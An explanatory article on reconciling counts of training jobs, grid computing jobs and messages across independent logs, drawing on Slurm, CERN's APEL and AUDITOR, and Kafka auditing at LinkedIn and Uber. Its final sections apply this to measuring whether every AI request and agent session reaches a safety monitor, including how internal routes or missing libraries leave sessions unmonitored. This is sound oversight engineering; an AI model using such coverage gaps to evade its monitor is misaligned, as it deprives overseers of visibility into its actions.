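# Cross-checking counts of compute jobs, training events and AI outputs across independent records

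## What is counted, and why two records of the same work disagree

Reconciliation means comparing two records of the same activity and explaining every difference between them, as a shopkeeper does with the till roll and the cash drawer. Organisations that run large computing systems can do this because several of their systems record the same work. The scheduler (the program that assigns work to machines) logs jobs, the training program logs its progress, and the billing system keeps a table of charges. A record is one entry that describes one event, such as a finished job or an answered request, and a log is the collection of records that one system keeps.

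People outside the engineering team depend on these counts. AI services use them to bill customers. The EU AI Act ties some of a developer's duties to the amount of computation behind a model, so a regulator needs a figure it can test. A safety team that monitors AI agents needs to know that every session reached the monitor. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists further uses, from budgeting inside a company to estimating the carbon emissions from training. It also notes that compute, unlike money and energy, has no generally accepted accounting standard. CSET's article is undated, but there is still no published standard that covers the whole subject.

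### The records of one training run

A training run is the whole process that produces one set of model weights. Suppose a developer does a run on a rented cluster. An engineer submits a job, the unit of work that a scheduler handles, and the scheduler opens an accounting record. This record typically includes a job identifier, the numbers of nodes and GPUs, the submission, start and end times, and an exit status, according to *Job Accounting Data Description*, a field list hosted at Purdue University. Meanwhile, monitoring software reads each chip's activity, temperature and power draw every few seconds or minutes. Each entry in this chip telemetry lists a chip, a time and a reading, but not the training run.

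The training program keeps its own log, which counts training steps. A training step is one update of the model's weights, computed from a batch of training examples, each of which is one item of data shown to the model. Every few hundred steps, the program also saves a checkpoint, a full copy of the weights and optimizer state from which training can resume. The cloud provider sends a bill, often in chip-hours. A chip-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour.

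These five records are hard to compare because large runs crash and restart. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a pretraining run that lasted 21.9 days on 6,144 GPUs and recovered from interruptions 103 times. The training program saved a checkpoint every 250 steps, and when it failed, the job went back to the latest one. Any work done since that checkpoint was not part of the final model, but it had still taken chip time and left entries in the logs. Reflection treats consumed batches, optimizer updates and the work represented in the final chain of checkpoints as separate measures of progress.

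Crashes are only one reason for a restart. *BootSeer* (Li, Zhi and colleagues, 2025) describes a ByteDance training job on 4,864 GPUs that went through 26 full startups, 10 of them for debugging, and 6 partial ones within 21 hours. Engineers also stop jobs when the training loss suddenly rises, when an experiment gives disappointing results, or when they need the machines for more important work.

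The number of jobs counted depends on how the user queries the scheduler. Slurm, a scheduler common on research clusters, can requeue an interrupted job under its old job ID. SchedMD's manual for Slurm's accounting command, *sacct*, says that when several records share an ID, the command lists only the most recent one unless the user asks for duplicates. In SchedMD's *Ticket 16998* (2023), a support engineer showed a customer one such job. The default listing had a single completed entry on one node, and the full listing also had an entry for an earlier attempt on another node.

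A hypothetical training run ends at training step 100,000, saves a checkpoint every 250 steps and crashes 39 times, always 125 steps after a checkpoint. Slurm requeues the job after each crash. Slurm also keeps a row for each "job step", which is a program launched inside a job, not a training step. In this example, the job has two job steps each time it starts.

| What someone counts | Count |
|---|---|
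| Training runs | 1 |
| Jobs, with duplicates hidden | 1 |
| Jobs, with every launch listed | 40 |
| Scheduler rows, job steps included | 120 |
| Checkpoints | 400 |
| Training steps behind the final model | 100,000 |
| Training steps that the chips computed | 104,875 |

If the engineer resubmits by hand after each crash, the count with duplicates hidden also becomes 40. The 4,875 repeated steps are still recoverable, because each launch begins at an earlier step than the last one reached by the launch before it. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) applied this method to two large models, using logs of each submission's start, end, and first and last iteration. An early 104-billion-parameter model lost much of its progress to rollbacks. A 123-billion-parameter model, trained a month later with more frequent checkpoints, lost less.

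Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Converting chip-hours into FLOP requires a figure for utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that the workload achieves. Reflection measured 21% utilisation in steady pretraining and 18% when it included the slow periods after restarts, so the choice between these figures alone changes the FLOP count by about a sixth.

### The records of one inference request

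Inference means running a trained model to produce an output, and a request is one call to the model. The customer's application logs the request. The provider's servers pass it to chips that are working on many other requests at the same time, so no chip-hour can be assigned to that request alone. The provider then counts the request's tokens, the units of text a language model reads and writes, and adds them to a running total.

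According to OpenAI's *Usage*, the reference page for its usage records, the records count model requests, input tokens and output tokens in each time interval. Web searches are counted separately, and costs are in a different record. Input tokens are counted in two fields, one that includes text the provider had cached from earlier requests and one that leaves it out.

Suppose a user asks an agent one question, and the agent makes six model requests and three web searches to answer it. The first request times out on the customer's side after the provider has finished it, so the software sends it again. The application's log then shows one question, the provider's records show seven requests and three searches, and both counts are correct.

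### Honest causes of disagreement

Mismatched units account for many gaps. *SLURM ACCOUNTING (sacct)* (2019), a set of notes from a university computing site, gets one row per job by keeping only records whose raw ID is a whole number, because the rest describe job steps. Wording can hide the same problem. Li and colleagues write in one passage that a week's 28,000 jobs were "assigned" more than 70,000 GPUs, and in another that they "requested" more than 700,000. That could be a real difference between requests and assignments, or a typo that added or dropped a zero.

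Failed work is harder to count because people disagree in good faith about whether to include it. Reflection's pretraining compute, for example, has three defensible totals. Its 6,144 GPUs over 21.9 days come to about 3.2 million chip-hours. Excluding the 1.7 days when the company used the cluster for other purposes gives 3.0 million. Counting only the steps that survived into the final model, which took 77.0% of the 21.9 days, gives 2.5 million.

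Two papers similarly report different counts for Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs over 54 days. The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) gives 466 job interruptions, and *MoFa* (2025) gives 419 unexpected failures. The second count is lower by 47 because it excludes expected interruptions.

Failed jobs can be missing from one of the logs. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), an evaluation of small coding agents, had a list of started jobs and a file of results. The list held 4,644 jobs, of which 4,620 became analysed runs and 24 broke off. Eight of those 24 never wrote a row in the results file, so a reader with only that file would count 4,636 jobs and see no sign that any were missing.

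Two complete records of the same work can give different daily totals if their days start at different times. OpenAI's usage dashboard uses UTC. According to Ternary, a vendor of cost-tracking software, Google Cloud's billing console uses Pacific time while its data export uses UTC, so the same charge can fall on two different days. Work that crosses a time boundary can also be counted twice. Slurm's accounting command returns every job that was active in the requested window, so a job that runs through midnight on the last day of the month appears in both months' lists. Each list also shows the job's full duration unless the user asks the command to cut times off at the window's edges.

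Google Cloud warns that usage reported late may roll over to the next month's invoice. In an example from Huawei Cloud's *Why Is Part of the Usage of One Month Included*, usage from the last hour of January 2024, reported five seconds after midnight on 2 February, goes on the February bill. Harness' *GCP Billing Delay* (2026) quotes Google's notice that a fault in its billing exports, reported on 14 January, lasted until 18 January, and that all the delayed data then arrived. A comparison made on 16 January could have shown a shortfall that no longer existed a week later. Missing measurements can also be mistaken for real zeros, since Slurm's accounting command prints 0 where the operating system gathered no data.

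Retries have the opposite effect on counts. During Beam's reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts at tasks, a server failure could interrupt an attempt halfway. The system then restarted from the original prompt, so the chips could do much of the generation twice for one finished attempt.

Providers expect customers to run into these gaps. OpenAI's *Exporting monthly usage details from the API Usage Dashboard* recommends the cost export rather than the activity export for matching an invoice, and tells customers whose figures still differ to check the organisation and the UTC dates. A third-party copy of an older OpenAI reference page, also titled *Usage*, says usage data "may not always reconcile perfectly" with costs.

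### What makes two records independent

Two records are independent when separate mechanisms produce them, so that one fault or one person cannot alter both in the same way. A dashboard is not independent of the data it displays. Reflection's engineers store per-step measurements in one place and compute the displayed statistics from that store on request. If the training program skips a measurement or somebody deletes rows from the store, the chart lacks that data too. Agreement between the chart and the store therefore shows that the query works, but doesn't confirm that the store recorded the training correctly.

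Reflection also sends a few core metrics, such as the loss, directly to an outside provider. Comparing the outside copy with the internal store could expose later tampering or data loss in either place. But the same training program produced both copies, so a miscount there would appear in both.

One column in a table can be calculated from others. In the accounting data that Purdue hosts, CPU time is the number of cores multiplied by the job's duration whenever the scheduler supplies no measurement. For those jobs, agreement between CPU time and the product of cores and duration is not evidence that the CPU time is correct.

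A developer's training log and its cloud provider's bill make a stronger pair, because different companies run the two systems and have different interests in the result. But the two records are independent only to the extent that their data come from separate sources. If the provider bills from the hours in the customer's own scheduler, the bill adds little to the scheduler's log.

### Net difference, gross difference and four levels of comparison

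Let logs A and B have *m* records in common, with *a* further records only in A and *b* only in B. The totals are *m* + *a* and *m* + *b*. The net difference is one total minus the other:

(*m* + *a*) − (*m* + *b*) = *a* − *b*

The gross difference counts every record that lacks a partner:

*a* + *b*

Two logs of 10,000 jobs each have 9,880 jobs in common if each contains 120 that the other lacks. Their net difference is 0 and their gross difference is 240. Errors that cancel in this way are called offsetting errors, and they can occur without dishonesty. For example, a cluster of 1,000 chips in constant use logs 744,000 chip-hours in January whether the month runs on UTC or Pacific time, but each total includes 8,000 chip-hours that the other leaves out.

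The weakest check compares only the two totals, which gives the net difference. It is easy to do, needs no shared identifiers, and reveals when a log has stopped recording, but it finds nothing in the example of 10,000 jobs.

Comparing totals by group or time window can reveal differences that cancel out in the overall total. If the 120 jobs missing from the second log ran on one cluster and the 120 missing from the first ran on another, the first log has 120 more jobs than the second on one cluster and 120 fewer on the other. If both sets are spread evenly over the same clusters and hours, the group totals agree too.

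The next check compares sums over the contents of the records. Suppose each job found only in the first log used eight chips for ten hours, and each job found only in the second used one chip for one hour. The job counts agree, but the chip-hour sums differ by 9,600 − 120 = 9,480. Summing an ordinary field still misses swaps between jobs of the same size, but summing hashes catches them. A hash is a fixed-length number computed from a record's contents, and almost any change to the contents changes the number. Both sides hash the fields they share and add up the results, in any order. Barring forgery or an extremely unlikely coincidence, equal sums mean identical sets of records. Unequal sums show that something differs but not which record, and a trivial difference in formatting, such as a timestamp in another time zone, is enough to make them unequal.

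Matching records one by one on a shared identifier is the strongest comparison. It gives *a* and *b* separately and identifies the records counted in each. It also finds pairs that share an identifier but have different contents, such as a job listed with 64 chips in one log and 512 in the other. Neither the net nor the gross difference includes these pairs.

Matching the records depends on the identifier they share. A Slurm job ID is a poor one, because a requeued job keeps its ID and the numbering restarts after it reaches a set maximum. SchedMD's manual describes a better one, the SLUID, which is unique across the accounting system and changes every time a job restarts. The SLUID also changes when a job is resized, so the related field OriginalSLUID, which stays the same, is better for a checker who wants one identifier per launch. The training program has to write that value into its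 own log when it starts. Otherwise, the checker has to pair the records by overlapping times and can easily confuse two jobs that start in the same minute.

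## Job counts in CERN's computing grid

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, shares the analysis of data from its Large Hadron Collider (LHC) among computing centres around the world, which together form the Worldwide LHC Computing Grid (WLCG). *Automating WLCG Job Accounting Validation* (Christidis, 2016) describes a grid of more than 170 sites in 42 countries that ran more than two million jobs a day. Each site signs a memorandum pledging computing resources to the LHC experiments, the large collaborations that run the detectors. The biggest are ATLAS, CMS, ALICE and LHCb. A site's job records are the evidence that it has kept its pledge.

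The same accounting system serves other sciences through EGI, a federation of research computing centres. EGI (2026) reports 8 billion CPU-hours and over 351 million jobs in 2025. The job count is 12% lower than in 2024 and averages a little under a million a day. This average doesn't contradict the figure of two million, because the two cover different years and different sets of users.

### From the batch log to the portal

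Job records reach the centre through APEL, a system that dates from 2006, according to *Accounting plans for the ENSURE project* (Corbett, 2026). The UK's Science and Technology Facilities Council (STFC) runs APEL.

A grid job enters a site through a compute element, a gateway that accepts outside work and passes it to the site's batch system, or scheduler. Both write log files. The APEL team's troubleshooting guide, last revised in 2014, describes the next steps. A program called a parser copies the batch system's log into one table of a database at the site and the gateway's accounting log into another. APEL then joins the matching entries into one record per job. The APEL client extracts these records, and a messaging program, SSM, sends them through message brokers to the central repository. There, APEL summarises the data and passes it to a web portal, according to EGI's *Accounting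 Repository*.

EGI's *Grid Accounting*, the reference page for the record formats, lists the mandatory fields of a job record. They include the site, the submitting host (which identifies the compute element), the local job ID, the start and end times, the elapsed time, the CPU time and a benchmark score for the processors. The number of processors is optional, although converting elapsed time to core-hours requires it. The page is also inconsistent about units, giving durations in seconds in its table of fields and in hours in a note below the table.

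APEL counts only completed jobs and assigns each to the month in which it ended, in UTC. A job that starts on 31 January and ends on 1 February is therefore counted once, in February.

A site can also add up its own jobs and send monthly summaries, each with a job count, instead of one record per job. The WLCG has pushed its sites to do this. By October 2025 it had opened more than 30 tickets against sites that still sent individual records, according to the notes of a WLCG accounting meeting. By June 2026, Corbett counted 135 sites out of 141 publishing summaries.

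### The synchronisation check

Records can go missing between a site and the repository, so APEL compares the number of jobs at each end. Kant (2007), in *APEL Accounting Summary*, presented an early version, which set the data in a site's APEL database against the data in the central one. Kant compared it to a checksum. The check works as follows:

1. The client counts the job records in the site's database, separately for each submitting host and month.
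2. It sends the counts to the central server in a short "sync" message. EGI's example gives a site, a host, a month, a year and a number of jobs, in this case 3,479.
3. The server counts the job records that have actually arrived from that site for the same month.
4. A web page for the site shows the result for each month, with the status ERROR if the two counts are too far apart.

An ERROR means that the site has to send its records again, or republish them. In *Republishing Accounting Data to APEL*, EGI asks the administrator to open a ticket first, because republishing a month of records can slow the repository for everyone else. The APEL team can usually identify which compute elements need republishing. The administrator then gives the client a start and end date, runs it, and restores the old settings. The new records may take 24 hours to appear in the check. If the error persists after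 that, the cause may be a faulty configuration.

A difference between the two counts doesn't show which one is wrong, and republishing fixes it only when the site's database is right and the repository is incomplete. Some sites found duplicate records in their databases after they upgraded to a new version of APEL. The check correctly reported an error, but sending the records again could not fix it. The APEL team's remedy was to delete the duplicates at the site and extract a new count, which should then match the repository's.

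The check also works only while a site is publishing, because a site whose client has stopped may send neither records nor a count. Kant therefore described a separate test based on time alone, which put a site in a warning state after 7 days without new accounting data and in an alert state after 31. Neither test covered sites that did not use APEL. EGI's reference page still says that, in general, only sites with the standard client send sync records.

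### The gaps of 2015

In March and April 2015, some records sent by sites never reached the repository. EGI's *Missing Accounting Data* (2015) estimated the loss at a couple of days' worth of published records and located it between SSM and the repository. At the time, EGI was still looking for the cause with the team that ran the message brokers.

The loss affected only sites that sent one record per job. Sites that sent summaries kept sending an updated one for the whole current month, so the next message replaced any that was lost. This works only if each summary starts from the first of the month. At a WLCG meeting in March 2026, one participant asked whether sites always did this, and nobody had checked yet.

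The synchronisation check found the March loss late. An affected site had the status ERROR for March and an alarm in the monitoring system from 3 April, more than two weeks after the records had disappeared. EGI had no such sign of the April loss, because a site's records and the repository's aren't guaranteed to match until the month is over. Before then, missing records may just not have arrived yet.

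EGI told the affected sites to resend everything from 11 to 16 March. With the standard client, an administrator entered those two dates, ran the program once, restored the settings and looked at the check the next day. Sites using the ARC compute element selected the same dates in that software. Sites with their own database had to write a query for the period. EGI suspected that the April loss happened around the 18th, and suggested that sites also resend everything from 15 to 20 April while they still remembered the steps.

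Both windows were wider than the couple of days that EGI thought were missing, so some records would have arrived twice. This kind of repair works only if the repository can detect records it already has. Double counting is also a risk when a site switches from individual records to summaries mid-month. In autumn 2025 the WLCG accounting group noted that someone had to delete a site's old data for the month of an upgrade from APEL's database, or the jobs would be counted twice.

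### A tolerance of 1%

Early versions of the check used a fixed number of jobs as the tolerance. Coveney (2023), in *Accounting Repository*, announced a rewritten check that warns at a 1% difference in record numbers. The new pages also break the counts down by submitting host, so sites can do some of the debugging themselves.

Coveney described the change as easing the threshold, which is true only for sites that run more than 100 times the old fixed tolerance in jobs each month. The new 1% tolerance is stricter for smaller sites. Coveney doesn't give the old value. If it was 100 jobs, the number of missing records allowed would have risen from 100 to 10,000 at a site with a million jobs a month, and fallen from 100 to 50 at a site with 5,000.

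At a steady rate, the site with a million jobs runs 10,000 in about seven hours. Two lost days, as in 2015, would be more than 6% of the month and still raise a warning, but a single lost night could pass the check. EGI's totals for 2025 work out at about 23 CPU-hours per job, so 10,000 average jobs would use about 230,000 CPU-hours. If each missing job had instead used eight cores for a day, the loss would be 1.9 million core-hours, and the check would treat it the same way because it counts records regardless of how much computing each job used.

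The breakdown by host can reveal losses that fall within the tolerance for the whole site. If ten hosts handle 100,000 jobs each and one of them loses 9,000 records, the site is only 0.9% short, which is inside the tolerance, but the faulty host is 9% short, which is easy to see in the breakdown. STFC's public *APEL Data Validation* service hosts the current version of the check, alongside an overview of when each site last published and a tool that tests whether records have the right format.

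A test at the University of Liverpool suggests that a large site may not need a margin of 10,000 jobs, because honest counts can differ by far less. In *Black Box Testing of APEL*, Steve Jones (2017) counted the jobs that four of the university's clusters ran in September 2016 and compared them with APEL's figures. He also compared the work done, measured in HS06 hours, which are processor hours weighted by the processor's score on the HEP-SPEC06 physics benchmark.

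| Cluster | Jobs, Jones's count | Jobs, APEL | Work, Jones's sum | Work, APEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC/HTCondor | 179,929 | 179,929 | 7,089,027 | 7,089,222 |
| CREAM/Torque | 66,047 | 66,047 | 1,780,150 | 1,780,198 |
| Vac (main) | 21,386 | 21,385 | 4,071,437 | 4,109,924 |
| Vac (remote) | 3,779 | 3,777 | 50,248 | 50,524 |
| Total | 271,141 | 271,138 | 12,990,862 | 13,029,868 |

The counts differ by 3 jobs in 271,141, while a 1% tolerance would have allowed 2,711. These figures cover one month at one well-run site, and a busier site might have more records in transit when the check runs. Still, a much tighter tolerance looks possible after the month has closed.

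The work totals agree less well. They differ by 0.3%, within the 0.5% Jones had allowed, and he attributed the difference to time zones, rounding, jobs at the edges of the month and slightly false assumptions. Nearly all of it comes from the main Vac cluster, where APEL recorded one job fewer but 38,487 more HS06 hours (0.9%). Comparing job counts alone would not have revealed this discrepancy, the largest in the test, and the site-wide total made it look smaller.

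### Reading the same logs differently

The synchronisation check starts from the site's database, so it can't detect errors made before records reach the database. If the parser skips some jobs in the batch log, they are missing from both the database and the repository, and the two counts still agree.

In *Accounting Verification*, Gordon (2014) told a meeting of the grid's managers about the experiments' complaints that APEL did not always agree with their own accounts, which they compiled from the output of their jobs. Gordon was concerned that APEL might be misinterpreting the batch logs, and that it might be interpreting the logs of different batch systems in different ways. The sites used at least five batch systems, including Torque, LSF and HTCondor.

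Failed jobs were one likely cause. Batch systems differ in how they report the end of a job, so one site might count a job that did twenty hours of useful work and then exited with an error code, while another site might leave it out. Gordon also asked whether sites reported processors, nodes and cores consistently. He proposed that a small team review the parser code, with at least two experts for each batch system.

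For his test at Liverpool, Jones wrote his own parsers, so that an error in APEL's would show up as a difference. But he read the raw batch logs only on the Torque cluster. For the other clusters, he used files that the site's accounting software had already written for APEL, because they were the most convenient to read. His count was therefore independent of the site's software from the batch log onwards for only 66,047 of the 271,141 jobs, about a quarter.

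### The experiments' own accounts

A comparison with the experiments' accounts covers the whole chain, because the experiments get their job data from the jobs themselves and not from the site. In 2016, Christidis, then a summer student at CERN, automated this comparison. On the fourth of every month, his script downloaded each experiment's accounts and the figures from the EGI portal, replaced the experiments' site names with the official ones, and merged the two lists. It kept sites that appeared in only one list so that missing sites could be noticed. It then calculated a ratio for each site and coloured it on a scale of 32 shades to make bad cases stand out on a graph.

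Christidis compared two quantities rather than job counts. The first was wall-clock time, the time between a job's start and end, multiplied by the number of cores. The second was the first multiplied by the processors' benchmark score, to get closer to the work done. Some batch systems complicate even the first quantity by scaling the times they report to allow for slower machines.

The sites' and experiments' records could not agree perfectly because they measure different things. The experiments now send pilot jobs to a site, and each pilot, once running, fetches a real job (the payload) from the experiment's central queue. The site measures the whole pilot, while the experiment measures only the payload. If a pilot holds eight cores for 24 hours and its payload runs for 23, the site records 192 core-hours and the experiment 184. Both figures are correct, and the expected ratio is about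 96%. Christidis therefore let each experiment have its own thresholds.

The results agreed well overall, but two sites had very large discrepancies, and the teams responsible found and fixed the causes. The project covered only part of the grid's work because ALICE and LHCb had no interface from which the script could fetch their accounting data.

CMS's figures were harder to check. *WLCG Accounting Task Force Update* (Andreeva, 2016) reported a substantial difference between them and the portal's, caused partly by a fault in CMS's own reporting code. Until CMS had fixed the fault in all its production work, its figures were useless for checking the sites' records. Notes of a CERN meeting also record an objection that CMS pilots schedule work in too complicated a way for anyone to compare their consumption with that of the payloads. Andreeva answered that an estimate of the average overhead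 would be enough to identify the problem sites. That is reasonable if the overhead is similar across sites, but if it varies, a site with high pilot overhead would look like one with bad records.

The comparison was most useful when CERN itself published wrong figures. In one incident, the accounting pipeline took in records of CERN's LSF batch system from both the primary master server and the backup, so it counted every job on the main system twice. CERN (2017) says that the error affected everyone and that ATLAS noticed it. In the other incident, a database query returned the CPU time of only some projects on CERN's cloud. The elapsed time was still correct, so CMS appeared to use its machines very inefficiently. CERN's team concluded that it needed better checks on both the input data and the final numbers, and asked whether it could automate a comparison with the experiments' data.

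Comparing the site's record count with the repository's would not have caught either fault. Duplicates created before the two counts are made appear in both, and a missing CPU time does not change the number of jobs.

Getting anyone to act on the differences was harder. In a later presentation, *How we can improve accounting data quality*, Andreeva said that sites had made little use of the validation tool and that no one was centrally responsible for chasing inconsistencies. Because accounting errors do not stop physicists from running jobs, they could go unnoticed until someone prepared a report for the bodies that review the experiments' resources. Corrections could take months. The WLCG then began asking site administrators to confirm or correct their figures every month, and one person agreed to go through the monthly comparisons with ATLAS and list the worst sites.

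The comparison with the experiments is still incomplete. After a 2023 review, CERN loaded the experiments' figures into a new dashboard alongside the portal's figures and those the sites had confirmed. In *Follow up on the WLCG review of accounting and pledge management tools*, Paparrigopoulos judged only the ATLAS data reliable. The CMS data showed a large discrepancy that might be real, LHCb supplied only elapsed time, and ALICE supplied no data.

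### AUDITOR, link by link

CERN has replaced the software at the start of its own accounting chain. Ben Jones (2026), in *Replacing the Legacy Tier-0 Accounting System with Standard Technologies for WLCG Accounting*, explains that the old system, in service since 2019, was reliable but home-made and hard to maintain. It also offered no easy way to reprocess data or to plot it when something looked wrong. The replacement is AUDITOR, which the University of Freiburg helps to develop. *Accouting tool AUDITOR* (Schnepf, 2024) describes how AUDITOR collects data from a batch system such as Slurm or HTCondor and stores it as records in a database. A plugin then builds the monthly summary from these records and sends it to APEL.

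CERN ran AUDITOR alongside the old system before switching. In June 2025, according to notes of a WLCG meeting, everything worked and the comparison with production data was under way. By early October a CERN engineer had found that the job counts in the HTCondor logs and AUDITOR did not match. In early 2026 she compared AUDITOR's data with a copy of APEL's data for CERN and found that those job counts differed too.

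At that point, the second error could have arisen when AUDITOR built the summary, when the summary was sent to APEL, or when APEL processed it. According to the notes of that WLCG meeting, a member of the AUDITOR team proposed checking whether the summary agreed with a direct query of AUDITOR's own database. The results came on 13 March 2026.

| Link | Result on 13 March 2026 |
|---|---|
| HTCondor logs and AUDITOR's database | Some differences, though far fewer than before |
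| AUDITOR's database and the summary for APEL | Agreement |
| The summary and APEL's copy | Big discrepancy, still to be investigated |

The notes have no figures, but the pattern narrows down where the large error arose. The summing step was sound, so the engineers could look for the error in the steps after the summary left AUDITOR. The comparison itself could also have been at fault, for example if APEL's copy dated from a different day or covered different jobs. The smaller differences at the start of the chain were a separate problem that the engineers could work on at the same time.

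Let *L*, *D*, *S* and *R* be the job counts in the logs, AUDITOR's database, the summary and APEL's repository. Then

*L* − *R* = (*L* − *D*) + (*D* − *S*) + (*S* − *R*)

Comparing the two ends gives only the left-hand side. If the logs hold 1,000,000 jobs and APEL holds 900,000, the comparison shows that 100,000 are missing but not where they were lost. If the terms on the right are 4,000, 0 and 96,000, the engineer knows to check the last link first. If they are instead 4,000, 0 and −4,000, the ends agree even though two links are faulty. Checking each link takes more work, since someone has to extract a count at every stage, but it shows which links are faulty.

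The cause of the March discrepancy remains unclear. According to notes of a WLCG meeting in the summer of 2026, CERN was running AUDITOR in production "without issues". The notes don't mention the gap. Presumably the engineers had fixed it or found that the error was in the comparison, since CERN probably wouldn't have gone into production with a large known error.

According to the WLCG notes of July 2025, AUDITOR also keeps its records of individual jobs after sending the summary. Keeping them matters more as sites stop sending such records to the centre, because the repository can't recount jobs from a summary. It can only confirm that it received the total the site sent, so any check on individual jobs has to happen at the site.

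Before the portal at the other end of the chain changed in July 2026, CERN and STFC automatically compared the figures in the old and new versions. The figures matched except at a few sites that the old portal had counted twice, according to notes of a May meeting between CERN, EGI and STFC. Because APEL had produced the monthly totals for both portals, the match was good evidence about the last link in the chain, but not about the earlier ones.

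The summer notes also mention that HTCondor occasionally reports absurd values for the resources a job has used. Comparing the links wouldn't reveal this fault, because if AUDITOR, the summary and the repository all copied such a value correctly, they would agree on a wrong total. The experiments' accounts could expose it because they don't pass through HTCondor's log. Under Corbett's plan for APEL's successor, the experiments' accounting systems are due to be connected to the new system in the third quarter of 2029 to help validate the figures.

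## Counting requests and agent sessions at several stages

The grid's check compares monthly totals, which is too slow for a company that needs to know today whether its safety monitor is working. A request to an AI model passes through several systems within seconds. A gateway receives it and checks the customer's account, a serving system runs the model, a safety monitor checks for signs of misuse or misbehaviour, and a billing system calculates the charge. If each system keeps its own log, an engineer can count the requests at every stage and see where any went missing.

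The best-documented public designs for this kind of comparison come from LinkedIn and Uber, which did not build them for AI. Both companies used Apache Kafka, software that carries messages between a company's programs. Like a request to a model, a Kafka message passes through several systems, each of which can count it.

### Counts per time window

At LinkedIn, a message went from the program that produced it to a cluster of Kafka servers in the same data centre, then to an aggregate cluster that combined several data centres, and finally to the programs that read it. According to besthub.dev, LinkedIn's Kafka Audit tool gave every message a header containing a timestamp and the names of the sending service and machine. The sending programs also regularly published counts of their messages to a separate audit channel, and LinkedIn could compare these with counts from later stages.

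A sample audit message on Apache Kafka's wiki has fields for a unique identifier, the time, the data centre, the stage, the range of messages covered and a hash of those messages. The sample is timestamped September 2012, so the idea was a few years old when LinkedIn presented its tool at a Kafka meetup in January 2015. Todd Palino announced a longer description of LinkedIn's Kafka system that March, in an email kept by The Mail Archive (2015). LinkedIn was then handling more than a trillion messages a day, and it missed its targets for speed and completeness a few times that year, according to Confluent's *Some “Kafkaesque” Days in Operations at Linkedin in 2015* (2016).

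Uber's *Introducing Chaperone* (2016) describes such a count in more detail. Chaperone, in service since January 2016, also counted about a trillion messages a day. Uber's pipeline had four stages: the sending program's Kafka library, a proxy server, a regional cluster and an aggregate cluster. At each stage, Chaperone sorted the messages of each topic (a named stream of messages) into non-overlapping ten-minute windows and sent the count for each window, labelled with the stage, to a database. If no messages were lost, the four counts for a window were the same.

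The counts are comparable only if every stage assigns a given message to the same time window. Chaperone assigned messages by event time, the time written inside the message, not by arrival time. A message created at 11:59:58 belongs to the window that ends at noon, even if it reaches the last stage at 12:00:07.

Alternatively, each stage can use its own clock, but this can cause false alarms. Suppose a gateway receives a steady 80 requests a second, or 48,000 in each ten-minute window, and the monitor starts to lag by six seconds during one window. The monitor logs 480 fewer requests than the gateway in that window, although it will process all of them. While the lag stays at six seconds, each later window loses 480 requests at its end but gains 480 from the window before, so the two counts match again.

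Uber had this problem itself. Many of its messages were in a format that took too long to decode for the first two stages to read the event time, so those stages used the processing time instead. Uber warned that the mismatch could trigger false alerts of data loss and said it was working on a solution.

### Late arrivals and duplicates

When messages are counted by event time, a late message still belongs to its original window, so a window's count can rise after a checker has compared it. Waiting longer before comparing reduces false alarms but delays the discovery of real losses. One compromise is to compare each window twice, a few minutes after it ends with a loose tolerance and a day later with a strict one. LinkedIn's later audit system reported both hourly and daily counts, according to besthub.dev. Chaperone also measured how long messages took to reach each stage, which helps in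 choosing how long to wait.

Agent sessions need more care than single requests because they can last for hours or days. If the gateway logs a session when it starts and the monitor logs it only when it ends, every session in progress will seem to be missing from the monitor's records. Logging the start of each session in both systems avoids this. The requests within each session also need to be counted, because the monitor may have received only the first one.

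Duplicates have two sources, and only one of them is an error in the counting. If a program sends a message twice, the pipeline really does contain two copies, and Chaperone was meant to expose this. But the counting system can also crash and report the same count twice. Uber handled this second case as follows:

1. Before sending a count, Chaperone's main service gave it a unique identifier and saved it to disk, together with its position in the message stream.
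2. Once Kafka confirmed receipt, the service marked the saved count as done.
3. After a crash, it sent every unmarked count again and resumed reading from the last saved position.
4. The program that stored the counts discarded any whose identifier it already had.

Without the last step, a crash between sending and marking could turn a count of 6,000 messages into 12,000. Uber left this protection out of the first two stages because they had to do as little extra work as possible. Those stages relied on programs to save their counts when they shut down properly, so a sudden crash could lose some counts.

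For AI requests, the corresponding rule is to give each request an identifier and each attempt at it a separate one. A customer's retry then appears as a second attempt at the same request, and the checker can count either requests or attempts.

### Alarms, and what is in use now

Before Chaperone, Uber learned of lost data when users of the data complained. A Chaperone job regularly compared message counts between stages and raised an alert when they differed by more than a set tolerance. Engineers could choose the tolerance for each topic according to how much the data mattered. In one case, the software that copied messages between clusters got stuck in an endless loop. Neither that software nor the Kafka servers raised an alarm, but the comparison of counts did. Engineers could then extract the messages from the affected time window and compare them one by one.

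Other companies needed the same information. *Auditing Your Data and Answering the Life Long Question* (Meriam, 2022) gives the example of Nielsen, an audience rating company whose engineers understood their data pipeline but could not tell which data it had lost or duplicated, or at which stage.

Both designs are still useful as worked examples, and the method of comparing counts by window does not depend on Kafka, but neither design shows what its company runs today. Uber has marked Chaperone as deprecated and not maintained on the project's code page. LinkedIn has outgrown Kafka and built a replacement called Northguard. Its message systems handle more than 32 trillion records a day, according to BigDATAwire (2025).

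An Apache Kafka proposal for auditing on the servers rejects auditing inside the programs that send and read messages, because teams used many versions of those programs, in several programming languages, and a company could not make every team install the audit code. A safety monitor has the same problem if it depends on each team adding a library to its agents. If a team leaves the library out, its sessions are missing from the monitor's log and from any session count that relies on the same library.

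### Monitoring coverage

Monitoring coverage is the share of requests or sessions that reached the monitor. With the gateway's log as the reference,

coverage = (gateway requests that also appear in the monitor's log) ÷ (all gateway requests)

Coverage is the number of requests in the monitor's log divided by the total number of requests. The total has to come from a record that the monitor does not produce, because a monitor cannot count requests it never received. If the gateway logs 48,000 requests in a ten-minute window and the monitor logs 47,520 of them, coverage is 47,520 ÷ 48,000, or 99%. If the monitor instead divided the requests it checked by the requests it received, it could report 100%.

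The 480 missing requests need an explanation before anyone can call them a failure. They might be late, or some might never have reached a model. If the gateway rejected 300 because customers had exceeded their limits, 47,700 requests reached the serving system, and coverage of those is 99.6%.

The denominator can also be too small. If another 2,000 requests reached the models through an internal route that bypasses the gateway and the monitor, neither would record them, and coverage of all requests would be 47,520 ÷ 49,700, or 95.6%. The serving system's log is a better source for the denominator because every request that uses a model has to pass through the serving system.

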